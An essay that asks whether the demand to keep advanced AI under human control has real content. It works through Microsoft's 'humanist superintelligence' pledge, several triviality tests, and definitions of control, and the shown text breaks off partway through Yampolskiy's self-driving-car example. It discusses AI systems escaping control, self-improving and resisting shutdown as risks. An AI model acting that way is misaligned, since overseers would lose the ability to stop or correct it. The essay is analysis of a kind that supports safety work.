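# Is "advanced AI must be controlled" a platitude or a substantive claim?

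## The demand for control and the complaint that it is empty

The demand that humans stay in control of advanced artificial intelligence reflects a worry about as old as the field. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. Within a decade, Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The people who build AI now make this demand themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that advanced AI must remain under human control, as Compton (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. Such statements are now common enough to draw the complaint that they are platitudes, true and agreeable but without content.

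### Suleyman's essay and the charge of sloganeering

Nadella's colleague Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and chief executive of Microsoft AI, had made the same demand at greater length ten months earlier. He announced a new research team on 6 November 2025, and *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) explained what it would build. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The "humanist" kind was to be "a subordinate, controllable AI" with real restrictions on its autonomy. Microsoft would aim to build specialist systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, rather than a single system that outperforms everyone at everything. Suleyman hoped this was "a common-sense approach to the field".

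He also seemed a little embarrassed by it. "It may seem absurd to have to declare it," he wrote of his claim that humanity should stay at the top of the food chain. In a shorter version the next day, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) prefaced the claim that humans matter more than technology with "To state the obvious". He also told a reporter that it was remarkable anyone needed to make such a statement at all (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Having acknowledged three times in two days that his main point might seem obvious, he could expect somebody to reply that he need not have made it.

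The reply came the same month in a column for the trade publication Computerworld, which Briefly's *Is Microsoft's 'Humanist Superintelligence' vision more than an empty slogan?* excerpts. The columnist argued that technology companies love marketing-tested slogans that sound like breakthroughs but turn out to be "old wine in new bottles". Because a slogan takes much less effort than a new idea, the columnist found it hard not to be cynical about Microsoft's announcement. The columnist then compared Microsoft's vision with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of most AI researchers and executives. The columnist described an AGI as able to take on almost any task, adapt to new situations without further training, and learn and act without human intervention. If most of the field wants such machines, a company that promises to restrict its machines' autonomy has at least said something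 the others have not.

There was also a commercial reason for suspicion. A contract with OpenAI had until recently barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, so when Microsoft announced its restraint, it was also announcing that it had joined the race. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, described superintelligence as "better marketing than science" for now, and the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. But doubts about a speaker's motives don't settle whether the words have content, since even an insincere promise can be broken and so must promise something.

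### Obvious and novel at once

One of Suleyman's answers in a December 2025 interview with Mishal Husain for Bloomberg (2025) makes the complaint of emptiness harder to sustain. Asked what superintelligence meant to him, he described a system that outperforms all humans combined at all tasks, and said it was very uncertain how anyone would contain or align it. He pledged that Microsoft would not continue developing a system with the potential to "run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He said everybody should agree to this, but thought it "a novel position in the industry at the moment". Bloomberg Law's news report on the interview, *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), highlighted the same two remarks.

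A claim can hardly be both obvious and novel unless people are reading it in two ways. Part of the explanation is that Suleyman said everybody "should" agree, which is compatible with few companies having done so. But that can't be the full explanation, because he said a little later that nobody wants to cause mass harm and that everyone is committed to the survival of the species. If his rivals already share the aim, it is unclear what is novel about Microsoft's position.

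The remaining substance of the demand for control is a commitment to stop work on a promising system until someone has proved it safe. Nobody wants a runaway machine, but this commitment is more than a platitude because stopping costs money and may give a competitor the lead. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported Suleyman's view that developers will have to give up some capability to keep humans in control, which he called "a very tough tradeoff" without precedent in the history of technology.

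"Novel" still needs qualifying. Goldman and Kahn noted that the start-up Safe Superintelligence already existed to build a superintelligence that remains controllable, and that Anthropic already had a team working on how to control one. Having a research team is a weaker commitment than promising to stop. Marketing AI Institute's *Microsoft's "Humanist" AI vs. Elon Musk's "Inevitable" AI* called Suleyman's essay arguably the first public offer by a major laboratory to hold back capabilities for the sake of control. That description is generous, since Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy had already provided for a pause if safeguards fell behind.

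The undertaking also became weaker during the conversation. Husain asked whether it meant that Microsoft would not release a superintelligence until it was confident of being able to control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," Suleyman answered, and called containment and alignment "red lines". But he had first spoken of developing such a system and of proof, while she asked only about release and confidence. A company could keep the weaker promise while building and internally using a system that the stronger one forbids. The sentence that everybody should agree to fits both promises, which suggests that it doesn't by itself settle which one Microsoft has made.

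### Two framings and some terms

Suleyman was moving between two ways of presenting control. In the common-sense framing, humans should stay in charge because they matter more than machines, an obvious requirement that anyone can understand and endorse without technical knowledge. In the technocratic framing, control consists of definitions, measurements, thresholds and procedures that specialists set and check. These labels are only descriptive. No organised school uses either name, and the same person often uses both framings on one occasion. Suleyman's line about the food chain belongs to the common-sense framing. His call for "provable, robust containment and alignment" was technocratic, as was his proposal to Bloomberg that companies submit to audits and declare how close they are to systems that set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously. The obvious half of his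 remark needs only the common-sense framing, but the novel half depends on the word "prove", and someone with technical knowledge has to decide what would count as a proof.

The key terms are used loosely. "Advanced AI" usually covers the most capable current systems and the stronger ones that developers expect to follow. "Superintelligence" ought to be narrower, but by October 2026 Nadella was writing about AI at large as "super intelligence" or plain "intelligence", in an essay that avoided the word "artificial". Heer (2026), in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*, attributes this wording to a wish to please the US administration. Readers now have to check whether a writer using "superintelligence" means a hypothetical machine or a current product.

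Alignment means that an AI system's goals match what its makers or users intend. Oversight means that people or tools watch what the system does and have the authority to intervene. A well-aligned system might do what people want without oversight, while good behavior from a badly aligned one might depend on someone watching. Suleyman calls for both alignment and containment, his word for securing and controlling a system, "constantly, in perpetuity", since a machine that keeps improving itself could outgrow any single round of checks.

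### Three complaints under one word

People who call the demand for control empty may mean that it is true by definition, that everybody already accepts it, or that it gives no practical guidance. Each complaint requires different evidence.

Microsoft's own wording gives some support to the charge of truth by definition. On the company's website, Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable". Taken strictly, this leaves room for failure, because engineers can try to design a controllable system and fail. Suleyman is less careful in the essay, where he describes an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box". If that is part of the term's meaning, no humanist superintelligence will ever escape, because a system that escaped would not count as one.

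Later the same month he used a definition to the opposite effect. Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025) reports that on a podcast he defined superintelligence as a system that can improve itself and set its own goals, said it could become too powerful for humans to control, and called it an "anti-goal". So one kind of superintelligence is controllable by definition, and the other is uncontrollable almost by definition. Neither definition helps anyone predict how the next large model will behave. The complaint is a good one against the label, but it does not apply to the bare demand that "advanced AI must be controlled", because the meaning of "advanced AI" neither guarantees control nor excludes it.

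Whether everybody already accepts the demand for control is a question of fact. As guest editor of a BBC radio programme, Suleyman said that plenty of people in the industry want a world in which machines could exceed human performance on all tasks, The Independent reported. His remark is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because those people may not share his view that such machines would almost certainly escape control.

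Other dissenters are easier to name, though they dissent from different things. Elon Musk expects that AI will be in charge in the long run and that "we just need to make sure that the AI is friendly", as Marketing AI Institute reported. He is predicting that humans will lose control, and he looks to alignment to make that acceptable. The techno-optimist manifesto of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Albergotti quotes as a counterweight to Suleyman, treats any slowing of AI as a cause of preventable deaths, so its objection is to the delay that control would bring. Only a reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on another member's repost of the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, objected to control as such. This reader thought that a subordinate companion much cleverer than its owner, with no goals of its own, would be horrible for both the person and the machine.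 On this evidence, the complaint that the demand for control is empty is nearly right about the wish for control, which few people openly oppose. The complaint is much less plausible about what people would have to give up for control, where the disagreement is open and well funded.

The remaining complaint is that the demand doesn't specify what anyone should do. TechRadar's *Forget AI, Microsoft is working on "superintelligence"* makes a mild version of it, saying that containment "sounds reassuring" but that there is no consensus on how to enforce limits on a system that can modify itself. Suleyman concedes this, writing that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer.

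The demand for control leaves much open, as Suleyman's statements on self-improvement show. TechRadar reported his view that superintelligent AI must never have full autonomy, self-improvement or self-direction. He told Axios that performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". Perhaps he meant that machines may improve themselves only under supervision; he did tell Axios that progress could not go ahead without constraints. But then what is allowed depends on the constraints, and an engineer could not work those out from the demand for control alone.

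Some versions of the demand are more specific. In October 2026, in remarks that Heer quotes from CNBC, Nadella called for an "emergency brake" that would let authorised people pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. An inspector can check whether such a brake exists. Microsoft had also published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026.

Answering one of these complaints does little to answer the others. The LessWrong reader proves that somebody rejects subordinate AI, but that doesn't help the engineer. A company could also write a precise rule for shutting models down that every competitor already follows.

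### The premises behind the demand

People who insist that AI must be controlled usually assume that control will not come about by itself, that it is possible, and that humans ought to keep it. Any content the demand has comes from these premises. Suleyman touches on all three. He describes a collective action problem in which less safe models may develop faster and operate more freely, which would not be a problem if control came about by itself. He admits that nobody has a reassuring answer, which leaves open whether control is possible. His reason for thinking humans ought to keep control is that "Humans matter more than AI."

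A person who rejects any one of the premises and accepts the rest can find the demand wrong or pointless, for a reason that depends on the premise. Albergotti suggests that business customers would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability, and someone who expects the market to deliver that has little reason to demand it. Someone who thinks a superintelligence can't be controlled has reason to side with the hundreds of prominent people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who called in October 2025 for a ban on building one. The LessWrong reader could accept that control is achievable and takes deliberate effort, and still not want it.

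## How to tell whether a claim is trivial

Critics who call the demand for control empty seldom explain how they decided this, and people can easily call a claim empty just because they are tired of hearing it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests that give better grounds for the judgment. The tests sometimes give different results, because a sentence can be uninformative in more than one way.

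### Reversing the sentence

The best-known test comes from *Applause Lights* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. At that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, a speaker had called for democratic, multinational development of the technology. Yudkowsky responded with two scenarios. In one, a consortium of democratic republics builds an AI, and the usual politicking gives some interest groups far more influence than others. In the other, rebel programmers build an AI in a basement and instruct it to poll everybody on Earth and do whatever the majority wants. He asked which was more democratic, and whether the speaker would feel safe with either. The speaker said the first sounded like a magazine editorial and the second like a film plot, and offered the Human Genome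 Project as a better model. Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a project like that, and the speaker said he didn't know.

Yudkowsky argues that the substance of democracy is its mechanism for resolving policy conflicts, since people who all wanted the same policies wouldn't need one. Someone who calls for democracy with no mechanism in mind is only cueing applause, like the "Applause" light in a television studio. He recalled a dictator who said his country was already democratic, though some factors were still missing, "like the expression of the people's will". Readers traced the remark to a 1981 interview with Argentina's president, Roberto Viola. If Viola could call his own government democratic, the word ruled out very little.

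Yudkowsky thought that reversing a sentence is enough to spot most applause lights. "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" becomes "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI". Hardly anyone would say that, so the original probably conveys nothing new.

The "probably" matters because Yudkowsky allowed that people have good reasons to utter sentences that would be uninformative in isolation. Such a sentence can open a discussion, stress the importance of a specific proposal, criticize an unbalanced one, or point out a connection the listener had missed. He objects to speakers who stop there. Applying the test fairly therefore means also reading the next paragraph of the speech.

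The test's result for the bare demand depends on where the "not" goes. "Advanced AI must not be controlled" sounds deranged to most people, though a few hold something like it. But the strict negation of "must" is "need not", and people say that openly. In December 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a blog post titled *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling* (ML is machine learning). He was objecting to legal control of research, not control of a machine, so he isn't a clean counterexample. Still, the demand is not obviously empty if a distinguished roboticist will contradict it in a headline.

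### Asking who would act differently

Brooks offered his own test in the same post. He thought AI was one technology among many. People had reached the Moon and built cruise missiles without it, so engineers legally barred from using AI could build swarms of killer drones by other means. He argued that anyone who dislikes what such weapons do should try to ban those actions. His view that AI was "not particularly powerful" is now out of date, but the test doesn't depend on it.

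Brooks argued that anyone who wants a rule must believe it will change at least one person's behavior, because otherwise it produces only the smug satisfaction of having enacted it. He asked the advocates of control to name one explicit change, saying "who would have to do what differently" and how that would make the world safer. So far, he wrote, "All I have heard is 'we must control it'."

The bare demand fails this test. "Advanced AI must be controlled" leaves out who must do the controlling, so no person or company can tell from it that they have to act. "Humans must stay in control" has a subject, but it covers all eight billion people. Nadella's emergency brake does much better, because developers who don't already have a way to stop a model in the middle of a task would have to build one.

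Brooks's wording needs two changes before it can test whether a claim is trivial. He asks both who must do what and whether the world would be safer, but only the first question bears on triviality. A law requiring every AI laboratory to paint its servers green wouldn't make anyone safer, but it isn't trivial because it requires laboratories to do something. He also asks what people would do differently from what they "currently are doing", which is too narrow. A ban on cloning humans may not change what any clinic does now, but it rules out something a clinic might want to try later. Many of the AI systems that worry people don't exist yet, so the test has to cover what developers are likely to do as well as what they do now.

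### Counting what a demand excludes

A forecast that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow can't be wrong, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally that a scientific law has more content the more it prohibits. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) showed how to measure a similar idea numerically.

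They begin with a complete list of the ways things could be. In their running example, a census of a community with three inhabitants records only whether each person is male or female and young or old. Four descriptions are available for each person, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The content of a sentence consists of the results it excludes. To measure the amount, one gives every possibility a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and writes m(p) for the total weight of the possibilities that a sentence p allows. Then

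inf(p) = −log₂ m(p)

A sentence that excludes half the possibilities, by weight, carries one bit of information, and each further halving of the remaining possibilities adds another bit. A sentence that excludes nothing has m(p) = 1 and carries zero bits.

Suppose a government must decide yes or no on four measures for advanced AI: a tested shutdown switch, an outside audit before release, a ban on unsupervised self-improvement, and human approval of high-stakes actions. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible packages, and for now each has a weight of 1/16. On a fairly generous reading, someone who says only that AI must be controlled is asking for at least one of these measures. The demand excludes only the package with no measures, so m(p), the total weight of the packages it allows, is 15/16. It therefore carries −log₂(15/16), or about 0.09 bits of information.

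Now suppose somebody demands the switch, the audit and the ban on unsupervised self-improvement, and leaves human approval open. Only two packages survive. Here m(p) is 2/16, and the demand carries 3 bits, roughly thirty-two times as much. The gap widens as the list of possible measures grows:

| Yes/no measures on the list | Possible packages | "At least one measure" | Three measures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
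| 3 | 8 | 0.19 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 16 | 0.09 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0014 bits | 3 bits |

However long the list, the bare demand still excludes just one package, while each fixed choice removes half of them.

These numbers depend on how the example divides the possibilities. If the government's list had a single item, "some control or none", the bare demand would exclude one of two possibilities and carry one bit of information, even though nothing about AI had changed. There is no natural list to use instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains that the possibilities for English as a whole are infinite, and that Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided this difficulty by working with very small artificial languages.

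The weights matter just as much. Carnap and Bar-Hillel remarked that equal weights look plausible to untrained common sense but are unacceptable as a final method, because nobody could then learn anything about the future from experience. With equal weights, learning that nine laboratories have installed a shutdown switch would give no reason to expect one at the tenth. Equal weights also look wrong for governments, which often do nothing. An observer who thinks there is a 90% chance that a particular government will adopt no measures should set m(p) for the bare demand at 0.1, which gives it 3.3 bits. If the other fifteen packages share the remaining 10% equally, the three-measure demand rises too, to about 6.2 bits. It can never carry less information than the bare demand, because whoever grants three measures has granted at least one. But 3.3 bits is well above zero, and a critic who calls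 the bare demand empty is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that nobody is seriously considering doing nothing.

A well-known flaw of the measure is that it gives a contradiction an infinite score, because a contradiction excludes every possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, and wrote that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi tried to avoid the result by requiring information to be true and measuring how far a sentence lies from the actual situation, but Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that his remedy fails. Whoever is right, a high score for a demand is only worth having if at least one package satisfies it. A politician who wants AI to be fully autonomous and also under human direction at every moment has excluded all sixteen packages, so no government could comply.

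### One sentence, two readings

A demand can do well on all these tests and still mislead if people agreed to a different reading from the one that does well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called sentences that invite this "deepities". The Dish's *Stepping In Contemplative Bullshit* (2013) excerpts a passage in which he says a deepity seems both true and profound only because it is ambiguous. His example is "Love is just a word". Philosophy Talk's *On Deepities and Bullshit* uses quotation marks to separate the two readings. The noun "love" is just a word, which is trivial. The claim that love itself is just a word would be astonishing if true, but it is false. An unwary listener accepts the sentence because the trivial reading is true, and thinks it important because of the false reading.

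Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, had already described the same device as a "Troll's Truism", and treated it as the simplest case of a larger one, the motte-and-bailey doctrine. The name comes from a type of medieval castle, where people lived on pleasant but poorly defended land, the bailey, and retreated under attack to a dank stone tower, the motte. In the doctrine, the bailey is a set of exciting claims that are hard to defend, and the motte is a set of dull ones that nobody can refute. Supporters retreat to the dull claims when a critic presses them and return to the exciting ones when the critic has gone. In a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Shackel stressed that a doctrine is a body of claims and so not itself a fallacy. Some supporters can therefore defend the motte while others assert the bailey. The fallacy is to offer an argument for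 the motte as though it supported the bailey.

"Advanced AI must be controlled" can mean that people should be able to stop a machine that is doing serious harm. Nearly everyone would agree with that. It can also mean that nobody may develop a system more capable than today's until they have proved that it will stay under control. Many people reject this stronger demand, and meeting it would cost the industry a great deal of money. A campaigner commits the motte-and-bailey fallacy by winning agreement with a description of a runaway machine and then counting that agreement as support for a halt to development.

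Companies can use the same ambiguity for the opposite purpose, earning a reputation for restraint from the bold reading and falling back on the safe one when a journalist asks what they have given up. Suleyman did a little of this in a December 2025 interview when, under questioning, he narrowed his pledge about developing a superintelligence to one about releasing it. But one answer is weak evidence, because Shackel's charge requires a habit of returning afterwards to the bailey, the bold reading.

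Neither Dennett's term "deepity" nor Shackel's "motte and bailey" fits the bare demand perfectly. The bold reading of a deepity has to be manifestly false, and Shackel also has falsehoods in mind, but halting AI development until control is proven might well be the right policy. The objection is only that this policy needs its own argument, separate from the one for the safe reading.

Shackel also demonstrated a way to detect equivocation. He took a passage by Michel Foucault about the politics of truth and replaced every "truth" with Foucault's own definition, which concerns procedures for producing and circulating statements. The passage became rather mundane remarks about institutions. One can do the same with a speech about control. Suppose the speaker, when pressed, says control means having an off switch in the data center. If the speech still supports its conclusions with "an off switch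 in the data center" in place of "control", the speaker has not equivocated.

### Three hard cases

"Doctors should wash their hands between patients" is a truism that too few people act on. Nobody asserts the reverse, so the claim is empty by the reversal test, yet many doctors would have to change their behavior to comply. A commenter on *Applause Lights* raised this kind of objection to the post's main example, a parody speech made up entirely of applause lights. The speaker wants everyone to avoid the risks of AI and realize the opportunities, to plan wisely, and to act neither in panic nor in blind enthusiasm. The commenter replied that these are reasonable policies that people generally don't follow, so the speech does have substance.

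The commenter is partly right, because people don't always do what they say, and the reversal test only checks what they say. Reminders can also be useful. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure assigns "17 × 19 = 323" zero bits because it follows from arithmetic, but they granted that, in a psychological sense, it might be very informative to some people. The hand-washing rule differs from the parody speech because a doctor knows at once whether he has washed his hands, while everyone in the speech's audience can assume that somebody else is failing to plan wisely. The bare demand that advanced AI be controlled is closer to the speech in this respect, since the people running a laboratory with poor safeguards may sincerely believe that they are in control.

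Other commenters pointed out that people do assert some of the reversals that Yudkowsky thought abnormal. Radical pacifists refuse to balance the risks and opportunities of a war, and somebody who believed that only AI could avert an imminent catastrophe might well tell everyone to stop analyzing the risks and build it. But if one dissenter were enough to make a claim substantive, hardly anything would be trivial, because somebody somewhere denies that the Earth is round. The number of dissenters matters less than what they are in a position to do. A single opponent of human control who ran a leading laboratory would make the demand for control more worth stating than a thousand opponents on internet forums would. A survey that found near-universal agreement would therefore not prove the demand trivial.

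The hardest claims to judge, and the most common in politics, are demands that everyone accepts until someone says what they would require giving up. One commenter's example was equality, which nearly everyone applauds until a speaker gets specific. Yudkowsky, with George Orwell's remarks on the word "democracy" in mind, argued that people can disagree with a specific mechanism because they can picture its consequences, so a speaker who wants to avoid criticism has a strong motive to stay vague. A reader can test such a demand by adding the sacrifice it requires and then reversing the sentence. "Advanced AI must be controlled, even if that means releasing it a year after a competitor" becomes "No company should give up a year's lead for the sake of control", which an executive could say to shareholders without embarrassment.

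Agreement that requires no sacrifice may still have value. Another commenter cited a study from Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*, in which volunteers collected signatures for the vague aim of keeping California beautiful. Households they had visited were later much more likely to accept a large, ugly road-safety sign in their yards. It is far from certain that this carries over to AI policy, but if it does, people who have endorsed the general demand for control may be readier to accept a version that requires sacrifices later.

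### The open letter of 2015

Seven years after his parody, Yudkowsky signed a letter that sounded a lot like it, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories thought it important to research "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls", and declared that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to the bare demand. Nobody would sign the opposite of either statement. More than 11,000 people signed the letter, including Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Suleyman, whom *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) lists as one of its authors. A commenter on *Applause Lights* found the resemblance amusing because the letter had marked a major milestone for AI safety.

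The organizations closest to the event agree about the milestone. The letter came out of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico of about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* reports that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by the end. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called the conference the turning point. A year earlier, fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment. Afterwards, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, and the main scientific society for AI hosted its first workshop on safety and ethics.

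Both organizations had reasons to think well of the occasion. The Future of Life Institute had organized it, and MIRI had received $300,000 of the grant money and was opening a fundraiser the next day. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, so some of the change might have come anyway. Still, the grants and the workshop happened even though the letter was full of truisms.

Part of the explanation is the exception Yudkowsky made in 2007 for slogans with specifics attached. The letter came with a document on research priorities, and an article with the same title as the letter (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gave numerous examples of research worth doing. Readers could also learn something from the signatures that they couldn't learn from the sentences. MIRI's writer had arrived expecting to field objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious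 risk, and instead found a rapidly forming consensus. Anyone with the same expectation would have learned a good deal from a list that included the co-author of the field's standard textbook and the president of its main scientific society. They would have learned almost as much if these people had signed some other bland sentence in favor of safety. So the reversal test gives the correct result for the sentences, but it doesn't measure what people can achieve by signing them together.

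The same institute's 2025 statement, by contrast, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be done "safely and controllably". A company working on superintelligence would have to stop. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Steve Wozniak, who also signed the 2015 letter.

### Trivial to whom, and compared with what

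Jamais Cascio, the speaker Yudkowsky had questioned at the summit, objected in the comments on *Applause Lights*. He pointed out that he had gone on to call resolving such conflicts an unsolved but important problem. He also said he had not been seeking applause. He had expected a semi-hostile reception, because he was arguing against the "rebel nerd" heroism he saw in much of the community working on artificial general intelligence.

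If Cascio judged his audience correctly, his call for democratic, multinational development was not trivial at the Singularity Summit, because it excluded the plan of anyone who hoped to build advanced AI with a few gifted friends. Yudkowsky's basement scenario was a caricature of that plan. The same call made in a parliament would have excluded nothing that anybody was likely to propose. Yudkowsky conceded that Cascio had brought up the Human Genome Project without prompting, but maintained that the real value lies in concrete proposals that people can criticize. The two positions are compatible, since the audience could tell which side Cascio was on even though an engineer there still wouldn't have known what to build.

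In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formula, the information that a sentence j adds for somebody who already accepts i is inf(i and j) − inf(i), which is zero whenever i implies j. If the sixteen packages again have equal weights, a regulator who has already settled on outside audits learns nothing from the bare demand, because it requires only some measure of control, and an audit is one. A minister whose colleagues have narrowed the choice to an audit or nothing gets one bit from the demand, which is enough to decide the matter. A critic who calls the demand trivial therefore has to specify an audience and a set of alternatives. The critic is very nearly right about people choosing between kinds of control, but the demand rules out skipping control, which others might be tempted to do to release a product sooner.

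## What "control" means

People use "control" to mean both being able to restrict or stop AI and getting what they want from it. The imaginary government that had to decide on four measures for advanced AI could choose only among restrictions on machines and their makers. It could adopt all four and still not get what it wanted from AI, such as shorter waits for surgery. It could also get shorter waits from machines that nobody in the government knew how to stop. The demand that advanced AI be controlled may be easy to meet in one sense and very hard in the other.

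### Controlling a machine and getting what one wants

Control of a system is the power to direct it, correct it or stop it. Somebody can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a train passenger can stop the train by pulling the emergency cord but can't send it to another town. Control of outcomes is the power to achieve one's aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook.

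They complain that by "loss of control", writers on AI risk usually mean losing control of the machine, and often imply that people would then lose control of the world, without explaining how. People can also lose control of outcomes while every machine still follows instructions. For example, AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm the courts. People could still switch off the chatbots that wrote it, but the courts would struggle to reach sound verdicts.

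Control also has a much weaker sense, in which people control a machine just because they built it and set it going. The psychologist Joshua Greene pointed out a problem with this sense in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). Asked about the Asilomar AI Principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, he said it wasn't clear what violating it would mean, since a human has in some sense delegated every decision an AI system makes. A post by the Internet Governance Project comes close to relying on this weak sense. It argues that humans set a machine's objectives, so an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people "does not eliminate human control or responsibility". This is a reasonable view of who is to blame, but as an account of control it makes the bare demand impossible to violate, because the people who released a weapon would remain "in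 control" even while it ignored every order they gave. The post also seems to use a stronger sense, since it urges humans to "get back in control".

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. They note that even people who discuss loss of control at length seldom define the term. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so keeping an office between 18 and 22 degrees Celsius is one goal, although many exact temperatures would satisfy it. The "entity" that sets the goal can be a person, a company, a country or even an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. The entity achieves the goal through a "system", such as a boiler, a workforce or a constitution.

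The qualifications exclude faster-than-light travel, which nobody can plausibly attain, and winning a lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably. The goal also must not be a foregone conclusion, or humanity would count as controlling the sun because it gets a sunrise every day.

An entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail or are no longer worth pursuing. A job applicant who keeps getting rejected can apply elsewhere or retire early, but someone who can't abandon a hopeless plan has lost some control.

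The system must also run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the target, turns the heating on or off, and then measures again to check the effect. A thermostat mounted directly above a radiator fails at the sensing step, because it measures the radiator's heat rather than the room's temperature.

Next, the system needs enough variety in its responses to handle the conditions it faces, a requirement from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A boiler that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety. So does a powerful boiler that its owner has set never to run at full power, because only the responses a system will actually make count. Chin and colleagues give the business example of Klarna, a payments company that replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its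 first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a human average of eleven. But service got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive promised to hire people again.

Finally, the parts of the system must be aligned with the whole. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if it puts the other at risk. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar. "Alignment" is broader here than in most writing on AI, since it covers drivers and departments as well as machines.

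Variety and alignment often conflict. Drivers who may choose their own route can get around a closed road, but they can also use that freedom for their own purposes. Rules that prevent this also leave them fewer ways to cope when something goes wrong. Chin and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which tighter control in one place tends to mean less control elsewhere. Managers who supervise researchers too closely, for instance, may never get the best solution to a hard problem. Controlling a machine more tightly can likewise reduce control over the results.

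Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goal and to the context, so under their definition a population could regain control by wanting less. Suppose machines came to run the economy, and people saw no way back and took up growing tomatoes. They would be setting plausible goals and achieving them. Chin and colleagues do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but their definition provides no way to decide which goals were productive.

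### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether humans are in control without specifying which humans, and at what level. A delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive without deciding how its driver takes each bend. If a company can shut down its AI model but the government can't, then humans are in control of the model, but the government isn't.

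They express this with a function of a goal g and a system s:

f(g, s) = yes, if g is plausible and s can reliably achieve it; otherwise no.

An entity is in control of a goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It can be in control of a goal without being in control of every sub-goal. For example, the company may deliver nearly all its parcels on time even if it cannot guarantee that a particular van arrives by noon.

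Chin and colleagues also define being in control in general, which requires an entity to be in control of any system it chooses, for any goal it chooses. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a single unrealistic goal would disqualify anybody. Their definition of control for a particular goal is more useful, but "humans must stay in control" doesn't specify a goal. They admit that loss of control in their sense happens all the time, such as when people miss trains or governments lose elections. Nobody could prevent every case, so they recommend trying to ensure that people can recover from failures.

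Greene's example of a walking robot shows why levels of control matter for AI. The person in charge is happy to let the machine choose where each foot lands, as long as that doesn't conflict with a higher-level command. This works less well when the task is open-ended. Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money. The manager keeps control at the higher level only because the employee respects these unstated limits, and a machine would have to do the same.

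### Four responses to "Please stop the car!"

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) presents a scale of how much a machine should fill in beyond its instructions. The paper first collects nearly forty published descriptions of the AI control problem and related problems. One is about keeping highly intelligent systems "strictly under human control", and another is about enjoying the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, which is almost the wording of the 2015 open letter. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, asks in his own version how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

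He then imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
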